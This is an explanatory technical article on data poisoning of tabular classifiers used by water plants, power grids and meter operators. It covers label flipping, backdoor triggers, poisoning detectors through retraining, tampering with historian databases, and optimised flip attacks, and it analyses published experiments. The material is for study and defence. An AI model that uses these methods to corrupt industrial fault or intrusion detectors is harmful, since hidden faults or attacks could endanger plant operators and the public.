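# Data poisoning of classifiers trained on tabular data from utilities and sensors

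## How tabular classifiers are trained and scored, and where corrupted records enter

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training records so that the trained model makes mistakes. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Most later research deals with images, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, their survey of more than 100 papers.

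Water plants, power grids and meter operators mostly work with tables of readings. A tabular classifier is a model that assigns a class to one row of a table. Poisoning has received less attention in these settings than the other main attack, which alters a model's inputs once it is in use. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed both kinds of attack for the power grid and attributed the gap to an assumption that nobody can tamper with the training. The way training tables are made gives little support for that assumption.

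### From the sensor to the trained model

In a hypothetical example, a small water pumping station adds one row to a table every ten minutes, recording tank level, inflow, outflow, pump speed, motor current and discharge pressure. After about a year the table has 50,000 rows. A technician marks each row as normal or as a fault, such as a clogged pump or a valve stuck half open. The utility trains a classifier on the first 40,000 rows, 2,000 of them faults, and keeps the last 10,000 for testing. This route from sensor to model is a common one. It follows the layers described in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries.

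Field devices are the lowest level at which corrupted records can enter. A level gauge can drift for a month as it fouls before anyone notices, and someone with access to the gauge or its firmware can add the same offset deliberately. Sometimes the person with a motive owns the site where the device is installed, as when a customer makes an electricity meter under-report.

The readings then pass to a local controller and on to the supervisory system (SCADA), the software operators use to monitor and control the plant. A wrong scaling factor after a repair corrupts every later row in one column. An intruder on the control network can change readings before they reach SCADA. Grid engineers call feeding false measurements to control software "false data injection", and Agah and colleagues found that it overlaps with poisoning. The same false reading can mislead an operator when it arrives and,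 once archived, corrupt a model later trained on it.

That archive, called the historian, is a database of past readings for the whole site. CISA warns that gathering operational data in one place creates its own risk, and asks owners to know who can view or modify it, including vendors who work remotely. The historian is a much better target for poisoning than the gauge, because a single stolen login may give an attacker access to years of rows at once.

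A technician works out the labels from maintenance logs, since no sensor measures them directly. The logs record when somebody noticed a fault, so the first hours of a slow failure often stay marked as normal. A dishonest insider or contractor can also change the labels themselves.

Next, an engineer cleans the data by filling gaps, converting units, removing outliers and joining in outside data such as the weather. A script that deletes extreme values may also delete records of real faults. Outside data also gives attackers a way to tamper with the training data. Agah and colleagues describe programs that forecast electricity demand from temperatures fetched from a weather service, and cite an experiment in which tampered temperatures in the training data made such a program forecast wrongly even with detectors in place.

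Training itself is vulnerable mainly when the utility outsources it. Cinà and colleagues treat outsourced training as a separate case, since a dishonest contractor can use any data and return a model that still passes the client's accuracy check.

Finally, the utility retrains the classifier because normal readings change as pumps wear and demand shifts with the seasons. NIST notes that operators often retrain detectors of attacks on industrial plants for this reason, using data collected during operation. An attacker can therefore feed in the signals that a corrupted sensor would produce, let the detector learn them, and carry out the real attack later without triggering an alarm. Researchers have tested this method on contaminated water-plant records.

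It is hard to tell an accident from an attack at every one of these steps. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, gives the rule of thumb that slow, gradual change suggests drift, meaning natural change in the data, while abrupt change in one or more columns suggests an attacker. The rule is weak, because the same guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change, as a cause of drift. A patient attacker who works through retraining can also shift the readings as slowly as a worn pump does.

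The training algorithm fits a wrong label in the same way whether someone entered it by mistake or on purpose, and CISA warns of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". Deliberate poisoning can do more harm than a fault such as a miscalibrated gauge, because a person might choose to corrupt the rows where an error does the most damage.

### Types of corruption, and what an attacker knows and wants

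Label flipping changes the class of a training record but not its readings. For example, a row from a clogged pump might be labeled normal. Altering values changes the readings in an existing row, and injection adds new rows. A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a set pattern, called the trigger. For example, the classifier might label any row normal if the pump speed is exactly 1,234 revolutions per minute. In evasion, the attacker alters an input at test time so that the model misclassifies it, without changing the model or its training data.

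Altering values and flipping labels require different access. An attacker who can tamper with a gauge but not the maintenance log can alter the readings and has to accept whatever label the technician assigns. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. With access to only the label file, an attacker is limited to flipping labels.

Attackers' knowledge varies just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings, as the contractor who built the pump classifier would. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Most real cases would fall in between. A former employee, for example, might have an old export from the historian and guess the rest. They could train a substitute model on the export, design the poison against that model, and hope it also works on the real classifier.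 Most black-box poisoning in the literature works this way, according to Cinà and colleagues. White-box attacks may be less realistic, but they show the worst case, and they include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

Aَ poisoning rate that looks modest in an experiment can be hard to reach in a plant. Cinà and colleagues class an attack as small if it poisons up to 10% of the training set and as medium up to 30%. For the pump station, 10% is 4,000 rows, or four weeks of readings. Somebody with write access to the historian could alter that many rows in an afternoon, but anyone tampering with live sensors would have to continue for a month without being discovered.

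Some attackers want the classifier to be wrong so often, on any row, that operators stop using it. NIST calls this an availability attack, and Cinà and colleagues call it indiscriminate poisoning. Others want errors only in chosen cases, such as faults on one pump, while the classifier works as before on everything else. NIST describes a version that suits tables well, in which the attacker flips labels within a subgroup of records that share certain feature values. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned records grows with the size of the subgroup rather than the whole table.

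### One confusion matrix

The pump classifier gives each row a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or above a decision threshold set by the utility, the row counts as a fault and raises an alarm. Running the classifier on the 10,000 test records, 500 of which are faults, gives four counts that form the confusion matrix.

| | Classifier raises an alarm | Classifier raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
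| Record is a fault (500) | 450 caught | 50 missed |
| Record is normal (9,500) | 100 false alarms | 9,400 correctly passed |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, here (450 + 9,400) / 10,000 = 0.985. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 450 / 550 = 0.818. Recall is the share of real faults that the classifier catches, here 450 / 500 = 0.90. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, or one minus recall, here 0.10. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.857. Because it is a harmonic mean, it stays low if either precision or recall is low.

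Accuracy is a poor measure of performance in a table like this, where 95% of the records are normal. A classifier that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.95 but a recall of zero.

Raising the threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose the utility raises it until only 10 false alarms remain, and the classifier then catches 350 faults. Precision rises to 0.972 and recall drops to 0.70. The classifier now misses three times as many faults as before, but accuracy falls only from 0.985 to 0.984.

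Poisoning can lower the scores of faults so that fewer of them reach an unchanged threshold. A new threshold repairs most of the harm if the faults still score higher than the normal records, but no threshold will if the poison has scrambled the order of the scores. The area under the curve (AUC) distinguishes the two cases. It is the probability that a randomly drawn fault scores higher than a randomly drawn normal record, so it does not depend on the threshold.

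All of these numbers assume a clean test set, meaning held-out records with correct labels and values. If an attacker has also changed labels in the test records from fault to normal, each of those faults that the classifier correctly detects counts as a false alarm.

NIST considers general damage usually detectable because it lowers the standard measures. Damage to chosen cases is much harder to spot. In the pump table, if one pump accounts for 20 of the 500 test faults, the clean classifier might catch 18 of them. A poisoned classifier that misses all 20 and is otherwise unchanged would have a recall of 0.864 instead of 0.90, and an accuracy of 0.983 instead of 0.985. An engineer could easily mistake these differences for ordinary variation between two training runs.

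### Rare faults, linked columns and near-copies

Faults are rare, so the classifier learns to recognize them mostly from a small number of records. The pump table has 2,000 fault rows among its 40,000 training rows. Relabeling 400 of them as normal changes only 1% of the training rows but removes a fifth of the fault examples.

The columns are related by physical laws. If a tank has a floor area of 50 square metres and takes in 10 cubic metres an hour more than it lets out, its level rises by about 3 centimetres between readings taken ten minutes apart. A half-metre rise in that time would need a net inflow of 150 cubic metres an hour, and if the flow columns show nothing close to that, at least one reading is false. In some public datasets, the relation between columns is exact. *Electrical Grid Stability Simulated Data* (Arzamasov, 2018) contains 10,000 simulated rows for a grid with one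 producer and three consumers, and the producer's output, p1, always equals the absolute sum of the consumers' values (p1 = |p2 + p3 + p4|). An attacker who alters only p2 creates a row that breaks this equation. However, Arzamasov marks p1 as non-predictive, and an analyst who drops it as redundant can no longer make the check. Physical checks also can't detect label flipping, because it leaves the readings unchanged.

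The usual way to make a test set is a random split, which means shuffling all the rows and setting some aside. This inflates test scores when rows close in time are nearly identical. With readings every ten minutes, most test rows have a neighbour in the training set that differs by only a few centimetres of tank level, so the classifier can score well by memorising the training rows.

The effect grows when engineers classify windows, which are stretches of consecutive readings, instead of single rows. If a window holds L readings and each new window starts s readings after the last, two successive windows share (L − s)/L of their content. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) examines the case of L = 700 and s = 1, where the overlap is 99.86%. In its experiments, all with random splits, widening the step from 2 to 20 readings lowered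 precision averaged over the classes by a median of 0.042, and widening it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Reduced overlap may not explain the whole drop, because a wider step also leaves fewer windows to train on. The 0.256 figure comes from only 14 matched pairs of runs.

Test sets can also contain exact copies of training data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of the widely used UCR archive, found such copies in 17 of the archive's 128 time-series datasets. In PowerCons, a set of household power readings, 67 of the 180 test series are identical to a training series.

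The remedy is to split the data by time before doing anything else. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of machine-fault data, cut the raw signal into contiguous chunks and assigned whole chunks to training or testing before making windows. A stricter test trains on the past and tests on the future, as the pump utility does with its last 10,000 rows. Even that can fail when each class comes from its own recording session, as in the set of 1,529 windows on which *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) compares four splits, from shuffled to chronological. A classifier could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack, and no split by time removes this problem, so the paper treats its detection scores on that set as an upper bound.

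Near-copies also make results look more certain than they are. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) notes that windows overlapping by 75% give about four times as many test rows as non-overlapping windows, but nowhere near four times the evidence. Suppose the 500 fault records in the pump test come from ten breakdowns of about eight hours each, and the classifier caught every record from nine breakdowns and none from the tenth. The recall is still 0.90. If the 500 records were independent, its standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. With ten breakdowns, it is about 9.5 points, so a five-point drop after poisoning could be due to chance.

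*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies covering 83 datasets on the security of industrial control systems. Fewer than half of the studies carefully partition their data, and none reports testing a model on streaming data, which is what it would receive in a plant. Only 15.7% of the datasets come from real operations.

A random split inflates the clean score, and in poisoning experiments it can also distort the measured damage, in a direction that depends on the attack. If an attacker flips the labels of scattered single rows, each row's correctly labelled neighbours may outvote it, so the harm looks small. If the attacker flips the labels for a whole breakdown, near-copies of the poisoned rows end up in the test set and the classifier reliably gets them wrong, so the harm looks large.

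### Ten percent of what?

The poison rate is the share of training records that are poisoned, but not all researchers use the same denominator. Cinà and colleagues write the poisoned training set as the clean set plus added poisoning samples. If the attacker adds rows equal to a fraction a of the clean set, the poisoned share of the final set is a / (1 + a). Adding rows equal to 10% of the clean set therefore poisons 9.09% of the final set. To poison 10% of the final set, the attacker has to add rows equal to 11.1% of the clean set.

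In the pump table, with its 40,000 clean training rows, four experimenters could all report "10% poisoning" and mean this:

| What "10%" refers to | Poisoned rows | Size of training set | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rows altered or relabelled | 4,000 | 40,000 | 10% |
| Rows added, as a share of the clean set | 4,000 | 44,000 | 9.09% |
| Rows added, as a share of the final set | 4,444 | 44,444 | 10% |
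| Fault labels flipped, as a share of all faults | 200 | 40,000 | 0.5% |

The second and third rows differ little at low rates but more at high ones. For example, adding 50% to a clean set makes the added records 33.3% of the final set. The last row matters most for rare faults, where the same 200 bad records can be reported as a 10% attack or a 0.5% attack, depending on the base. A 10% attack on the whole table would use 4,000 bad records, so the two 10% figures are not comparable.

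## What wrong labels do to accuracy, precision and recall

Label flipping is the easiest kind of poisoning to analyse because it changes only the probability of each label. A few lines of algebra predict its effect on an ideal classifier. Trained classifiers usually do worse than the algebra predicts. Two older experiments, one on malware and one on network attacks, provide a rough check on the algebra and its limits.

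### Flipping both classes at random

Let x stand for the readings in one row of the pump table, and p(x) for the true probability that a row with those readings is a fault. This probability is often strictly between 0 and 1, because a high motor current can come from a half-clogged pump or from a healthy one under heavy load. An ideal classifier would output p(x) exactly and, with a decision threshold of 0.5, raise an alarm whenever p(x) is at least 0.5.

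Now suppose an attacker flips each label with the same probability e, whatever its class. A row can end up with a fault label because it was a fault and the attacker left it alone, which has probability (1 − e)p(x), or because it was normal and the attacker flipped it, which has probability e(1 − p(x)). The sum is

e + (1 − 2e)p(x)

A classifier that learns perfectly from the poisoned table learns this quantity instead of p(x). At e = 0.1, a row with a true probability of 0.9 scores 0.82, a row at 0.2 scores 0.26, and a row at 0.5 stays at 0.5. As long as e is below 0.5, every other score moves towards 0.5 but none crosses it. The ideal classifier therefore raises the same alarms as before, and its accuracy, precision and recall don't change. The scores also keep their order, so the AUC stays the same. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the classifier learns to predict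 the wrong class.

The result depends on the threshold of 0.5. For another threshold t, the poisoned classifier raises an alarm when p(x) is at least (t − e)/(1 − 2e). A utility that fears missed faults more than false alarms might set t at 0.08. After a 10% flip, even a row with no chance of being a fault scores 0.1, so every row raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.95, no row raises an alarm, because no score can exceed 0.9.

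The same algebra applies to accidental mislabelling. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025), which deals only with accidental errors, uses the standard terms. Noise is symmetric when a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, and asymmetric when errors favour a specific class.

### Why trained models still lose

Real classifiers have to estimate p(x) from a limited number of rows, and flipped labels make this harder. At a flip rate of e = 0.1, the gap between a row with p(x) = 0.4 and one with p(x) = 0.6 shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16. Near the threshold, a classifier needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many rows to detect the same difference, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

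With enough training data, the harm from wrong labels can almost vanish. *TabPFN* (2025) tested a neural network of the same name, pretrained to classify new tables, on simulated data where the best possible classifier is known. The network matched that classifier with more than 2,000 training samples when the labels were clean, and nearly matched it from 5,000 samples at a noise level of 0.3. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) flipped up to 35% of the labels for the same model and found no fall in AUC, as the algebra predicts. Both results come from data with a simple structure, which is rare in data from a plant historian.

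Some models memorise wrong labels instead of averaging over them. The clearest case is a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training row. If all the rows in some region are truly normal and the attacker has flipped the labels of 10% of them, this classifier is wrong 10% of the time there. Taking a majority vote of the five nearest rows cuts the error to 0.9%, because at least three of the five labels would have to be wrong. An unrestricted decision tree behaves like the single-neighbour classifier, since it can keep splitting until each flipped row has its own branch.

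Large neural networks can memorise wrong labels too. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) changed 40% of the labels in five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image set, to the label of a similar class. After 40 passes through the data, the network gave the wrong label to between 99.3% and 100% of the mislabelled training images that the paper tracked.

A model that is too simple for the data fails for a different reason, and the problem is worse when faults are rare. In a table of 10,000 training records with 500 faults, flipping 10% of the labels in each class relabels 50 faults as normal and 950 normal records as faults. Only 450 of the 1,400 records now labelled as faults (32%) are real faults.

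A flexible classifier can still work well despite these errors, because the 950 false faults are scattered among 8,550 correctly labelled normal records and are outnumbered almost everywhere. The errors do impair a classifier that summarises each class by its average, because they shift those averages. If the average normal record is at 0 on a line and the average fault is at 1, the records labelled as faults now average 0.32 and those labelled normal average 0.006, so the midpoint between them drops from 0.5 to 0.16. The classifier then raises an alarm for any record at least a sixth of the way from the average normal record to the average fault.

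Linear discriminant analysis, an old method that also relies on class averages, was not robust to label noise in one of the two simulations in *TabPFN*. In the other, it did badly because it draws a straight boundary and the true boundary was curved. Logistic regression also draws a straight boundary, and in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits lowered its accuracy by 7 percentage points.

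### Flipping one class only

An attacker who wants to hide faults would relabel faults as normal and leave the normal rows alone. If a row with features x is a fault with probability p(x), and the attacker relabels a random share f of the faults, the row has a fault label with probability (1 − f)p(x). That probability reaches 0.5 only when p(x) is at least 0.5/(1 − f). Relabelling 30% of the faults therefore raises the effective threshold on p(x) from 0.5 to 0.714.

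Rows between those two values used to raise an alarm and now pass as normal, so recall falls. The lost alarms were doubtful, false between 29% and 50% of the time, so the ideal classifier's precision rises. A trained model's precision may rise or fall. Once f exceeds one half, the ideal classifier never raises an alarm.

Relabeling normal rows as faults lowers the effective threshold. If the attacker relabels a share g of the normal rows, the threshold becomes (0.5 − g)/(1 − g), which is 0.375 for g = 0.2. Most of the new alarms are false, so precision falls, while recall rises a little.

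An attacker would have to change 600 labels to relabel 30% of the faults in the pump utility's 40,000 training rows, and 7,600 to relabel 20% of the normal rows.

Neither attack changes the order of an ideal classifier's scores. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 therefore exactly cancels the effect of relabelling 30% of faults, but the utility would need to know that 30% had been relabelled. One threshold, the share of training rows labelled as faults, adjusts by itself. In the pump table, the attack reduces that share from 5% to 3.5%. The score of a row with p(x) = 0.05 also falls from 0.05 to 0.035, so the same rows raise alarms. However, such a low threshold gives many false alarms even on clean data.

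The algebra also implies that small one-sided flips do little when the classes are well separated, because few rows lie between the old threshold and the new one. For example, *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) relabelled 56 and then 113 of the 1,134 attack records in a quantum classifier's training pool, about 5% and 10%. The predicted thresholds are 0.526 and 0.556, and the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. However, its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points across random starting values, so the experiment could not have detected a small change in accuracy.

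Larger one-sided flips do more harm. *ITBoost* (2026) compared several models on the public Jasmine table and found that TabPFN's performance declined more sharply under severe asymmetric noise. The paper promotes its own noise-resistant method, but this result agrees with the algebra.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports an experiment on a classifier that recognises vehicles from sound. When 48 trucks in the training set were relabelled as cars, the classifier called 95.7% of the test trucks cars, compared with almost none before. Relabelling four times as many trucks had the same effect. The 48 trucks were 0.5% of the training set, and trucks made up about 3% of it, so about a sixth of the trucks were mislabelled. The algebra doesn't explain the result, because mislabelling a sixth of the trucks should have raised the effective threshold only to about 0.6.

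Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% after the 48 flips. The paper's explanation is that losing one class can lower accuracy by at most that class's share of the records, here about 3 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. That limit holds if trucks make up the same share of the test set. But if the clean model recognised trucks and the poisoned model missed nearly all of them, accuracy should still have dropped by close to 3 points. The clean model may already have been bad at recognising trucks and mistaken them for something other than cars. The experiment is good evidence that the loss of a rare class can go unnoticed in overall accuracy, but weaker evidence that 48 flipped labels are enough to cause that loss.

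### A damaged model or damaged test labels

The same concealment appears in the pump utility's test set of 10,000 records. Suppose poisoning has left the utility with a classifier that gives these counts:

| | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 450 | 300 |
| Faults missed | 50 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Normal records correctly passed | 9,400 | 9,460 |

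The poisoned classifier misses four times as many faults as the clean one. Its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.60, but its accuracy only falls from 0.985 to 0.976, and its precision rises from 0.818 to 0.882. Operators would see fewer alarms and find that a larger share of them were real, which looks like an improvement.

Wrong labels in the test set can lower measured accuracy by a similar amount even when nothing is wrong with the classifier. If a binary classifier is right 98% of the time and 10% of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884, because it is marked correct when it and the label are both right or both wrong. Even a perfect model would score 0.90. If the utility knows the flip rate e, it can recover the true accuracy by subtracting e from the measured accuracy and dividing the result by (1 − 2e), which here gives (0.884 − 0.1)/0.8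 = 0.98.

Precision and recall help tell the two problems apart. The table below shows the clean pump classifier's scores on test sets with two kinds of damaged labels, alongside the poisoned classifier's scores.

| Classifier | Test labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | 0.985 | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| Poisoned | Correct | 0.976 | 0.882 | 0.600 | 0.714 |
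| Clean | 30% of faults relabelled normal | 0.973 | 0.573 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| Clean | 10% of every class flipped | 0.888 | 0.755 | 0.296 | 0.426 |

The second and third rows have almost the same accuracy and F1 score, but recall has dropped sharply in the second, while only precision has in the third. Precision drops there because the classifier detects real faults that are now labeled normal. The last row is the most misleading because random flips add 950 false "faults" to the test set, so a sound classifier that correctly treats nearly all of them as normal appears to miss 70% of faults.

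An engineer who sees such numbers should therefore recheck a sample of the test labels by hand before concluding that the model is at fault. A poisoned model is harder to detect when the test labels have the same corruption, because its mistakes count as correct answers.

Averaging can also hide a fall in recall. Some software reports the mean recall over both classes, weighted by the number of records in each. This weighted mean equals accuracy, because it adds up the correct predictions in every class and divides by the total number of records. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoned classifiers for networks of connected devices, reports an accuracy of 0.906 and a recall of 0.906 for its best model under label flipping. The match suggests that this recall is a weighted average, in which case it adds no information about missed attacks.

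### Malware on phones

The first of the two older experiments compared random with one-sided label flips. In *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*, Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2021) used a table of Android apps, some of which stole data. Each column counts how often an app made a particular sequence of three system calls. The researchers trained on 60% of the data, tested on a clean 20%, and used poison rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

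They ran the random attack on four kinds of model. Clean accuracy was between 97.4% and 99.5%. Results for the decision tree come further down; those for the other three, in percent, were:

| Model | Poison rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 82.50 | 77.33 | 81.21 | 79.22 | 82.30 |
| Random forest | 100 | 64.59 | 56.27 | 61.96 | 58.98 | 64.20 |
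| Logistic regression | 25 | 92.97 | 94.62 | 87.87 | 91.12 | 92.20 |
| Logistic regression | 100 | 86.66 | 88.67 | 77.43 | 82.67 | 85.26 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 25 | 91.95 | 89.93 | 90.54 | 90.23 | 91.73 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 100 | 61.28 | 52.46 | 61.37 | 56.57 | 61.30 |

Some training labels must still have been correct in the 100% rows. A model trained on fully reversed labels would get almost every test record wrong, but logistic regression got 86.66% right. The published procedure picks a record at random, flips its label and repeats until it reaches the chosen percentage. If it can pick the same record twice, the second flip restores the label, and a "100%" attack leaves only about 43% of the labels wrong. The paper also describes injecting the flipped samples into the training set, and adding a flipped copy of every record would make half the labels wrong. Either explanation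 would fit the results better than the literal reading, but it is uncertain what the percentages are measured against.

The one-sided attack relabelled malware as benign, and Ramirez and colleagues tried it only on the decision tree. They flipped labels only on malware apps with non-zero counts in the columns that mattered most to the classifier, so the selection within the malware class was not purely random. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published figures.

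| Attack on the decision tree | Poison rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC | Recall of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.77 | 98.48 | 98.54 | 98.51 | 98.74 | 98.9 |
| Random | 25 | 81.98 | 77.71 | 78.70 | 78.20 | 81.48 | 84.3 |
| Random | 50 | 78.02 | 71.11 | 78.30 | 74.53 | 78.06 | 77.8 |
| Random | 75 | 66.34 | 57.94 | 65.90 | 61.66 | 66.27 | 66.6 |
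| Random | 100 | 56.65 | 47.67 | 56.57 | 51.74 | 56.64 | 56.7 |
| One-sided | 25 | 87.68 | 77.46 | 98.76 | 86.82 | 89.36 | 80.0 |
| One-sided | 50 | 78.21 | 65.41 | 98.63 | 78.66 | 81.14 | 63.7 |
| One-sided | 75 | 68.92 | 57.02 | 98.85 | 72.32 | 73.45 | 48.1 |
| One-sided | 100 | 58.02 | 49.45 | 98.91 | 65.94 | 64.21 | 29.5 |

When Ramirez and colleagues label malware as benign, their table shows recall steady near 98.8% and precision falling to 49%. At first sight this contradicts the algebra, since such one-sided errors should lower recall, not precision. It also conflicts with their own description of the results, where they write that the attack hurts recall in particular.

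The likely explanation is that their software treated benign apps as the positive class. In that case, the "recall" column gives the share of benign apps that the classifier passed, and the last column gives malware recall, the share of malware that it caught, which falls from 98.9% to 29.5%. The precision of malware alarms, calculated on the same assumption, never drops below 97%. This is a strong example of the predicted pattern. If the positive class was malware, the flips must have run from benign to malign, and the table would match the prediction for that direction instead.

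Random flips hurt both classes about equally, which also fits. However, the decision tree lost 17 points of accuracy at the lowest flip rate, whereas the ideal classifier would have lost none. The tree probably lost most of those points by memorising flipped labels, since logistic regression, which has much less room to memorise, lost under 5. One row of the published results is unreliable, because the figures for the random forest at 50% are identical to those for the decision tree at 25%. Somebody probably copied them by mistake.

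### Attacks on a network

Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, compared flipping labels at random with flipping labels near the decision boundary. They trained on 125,973 connection records, each with 41 columns, from KDD Cup 99, a benchmark built on a simulated military network rather than a supply chain. They give the random flip rate as 20% in most of the paper but as 0.1 in the analysis section. In the second attack, they changed the labels of records within a distance of 0.5 of the boundary, but they don't state how many.

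| Model | Training labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Clean | 0.858 | 0.921 | 0.821 | 0.868 |
| Logistic regression | Random flips | 0.870 | 0.922 | 0.843 | 0.881 |
| Logistic regression | Flips near boundary | 0.549 | 0.561 | 0.954 | 0.707 |
| Random forest | Clean | 0.825 | 0.973 | 0.713 | 0.823 |
| Random forest | Random flips | 0.809 | 0.946 | 0.704 | 0.808 |
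| Random forest | Flips near boundary | 0.829 | 0.976 | 0.717 | 0.826 |
| Support vector classifier | Clean | 0.844 | 0.958 | 0.759 | 0.847 |
| Support vector classifier | Random flips | 0.848 | 0.957 | 0.767 | 0.851 |
| Support vector classifier | Flips near boundary | 0.569 | 0.569 | 1.000 | 0.725 |
| XGBoost | Clean | 0.829 | 0.973 | 0.720 | 0.828 |
| XGBoost | Random flips | 0.862 | 0.974 | 0.779 | 0.866 |
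| XGBoost | Flips near boundary | 0.840 | 0.974 | 0.738 | 0.840 |

This table corrects one figure from the paper, the accuracy of the support vector classifier trained on clean data. The paper reports 0.847, which is also its figure for the F1 score, but the classifier's precision and recall imply an accuracy of 0.844.

Butt and colleagues report that after random flips, accuracy rose for three of the four models, including by 3.3 points for XGBoost, and fell by 1.6 points for the random forest. This contradicts their conclusion that random flips lowered every measure for every model. An eight-layer neural network, which they tested separately, lost about 0.02 in F1 on each class. The lack of a consistent effect is roughly what the algebra predicts for random flips at 10% or 20% in a training set this large. The algebra doesn't predict an improvement, and one run per condition is too few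 to tell whether the gains are real.

The test set may be part of the reason. The neural network scored 0.994 on held-out training data and 0.866 on the test set, so the two sets differ a lot. The paper gives the size of the test set as 25,194 records, but the reported accuracies correspond to whole numbers of records only if the set has 22,544, of which 12,833 are attacks. These counts match the official test file of NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of the benchmark. That file includes types of attack that never occur in the training data. When the test data differ this much from the training data, a model that fits the training data slightly less closely can do better by luck.

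Flipping labels near the boundary made the support vector classifier call every record an attack, and logistic regression did so for 98.6% of the normal records. Butt and colleagues nevertheless describe this attack as the less successful of the two and logistic regression as the most resilient model. The F1 scores may have misled them. In a test set with 57% attacks, a model that flags every record gets a tolerable-looking F1 of 0.725 even though it can't tell attacks from normal records. The algebra for random flips doesn't apply here because the chance of a flip depends on the readings. Choosing which records to flip is a much stronger attack than flipping them at random.

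### Tests since 2025

The closest recent experiments use network traffic and device records, so random and one-sided label flips still need to be compared on readings from water plants or power grids. *FortiNIDS*, a 2025 study of intrusion detection for smart cities, tested one-sided flips by relabelling 30% of the benign training records as malicious, selecting them by a model's confidence scores. The share of benign test records that raised false alarms then passed 30% for gradient boosting and reached 71.8% for a random forest.

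Random flips at the same rate would have done far less damage, because a clearly benign record would score 0.3, still below the threshold. But if the selected records all resemble one another, almost every record like them has the wrong label, and a model that learns those labels will misjudge about 30% of benign traffic. That is close to the result for gradient boosting, but it doesn't explain most of the random forest's false alarms.

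The closest match for flips that hide attacks is *Robust IoT security using isolation forest and one class SVM algorithms* (2025), in which Zahoor, Abbasi and colleagues changed 30% of the attack labels to normal in the TON_IoT dataset. TON_IoT contains sensor readings, system logs and network traffic from connected devices. Their models are normal-only detectors, which train only on records labelled normal. The threshold algebra doesn't apply to such detectors. The dataset has 288,929 normal and 161,043 attack records, so after a 30% flip, one in seven of the records labelled normal is really an attack, and the detector learns to treat those attacks as normal.

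## Labels and records chosen to do the most damage

Random flips don't harm an ideal classifier, because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones among records with similar readings. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can concentrate the flips among similar records until the wrong labels are in the majority. Suppose faults and normal records in the pump table are cleanly separated and the attacker can flip 4,000 of the 40,000 labels. Flipping just over half the labels in a region of readings reverses the classifier's answer for the whole region, so 4,000 flips can make it wrong on almost 8,000 rows, an error rate of nearly 20%. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) cites a theoretical bound of the same size, twice the share of flipped labels.

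This estimate assumes a classifier flexible enough to fit any region. Against a real model, the attacker has to work out which flips do the most harm, which is a hard computing problem.

### A problem with two levels

Let x₁ to xₙ be the readings in the n training records and y₁ to yₙ their correct labels, each +1 for a fault or −1 for a normal record. The attacker looks for a new list of labels, z. Xiao and colleagues state the problem in roughly this form:

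choose z to maximise R(f_z)

where f_z is the classifier trained on the readings x and the labels z,

and zᵢ differs from yᵢ for at most L records

R is the classifier's error rate on new, correctly labelled records, and L is the attacker's budget. The problem has two levels because training is itself an optimisation, and the attacker must find the classifier that best fits a candidate z before scoring z. If the attacker injects records instead, the unknowns are the new rows' readings and sometimes their labels. A utility that removes suspicious rows before training adds another step between the attacker's choice and the result. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) includes this step in its version of the problem.

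The attacker can't compute R either, since it depends on records that nobody has collected yet. The usual substitute is the error on the training records with their original labels, or on a separate sample.

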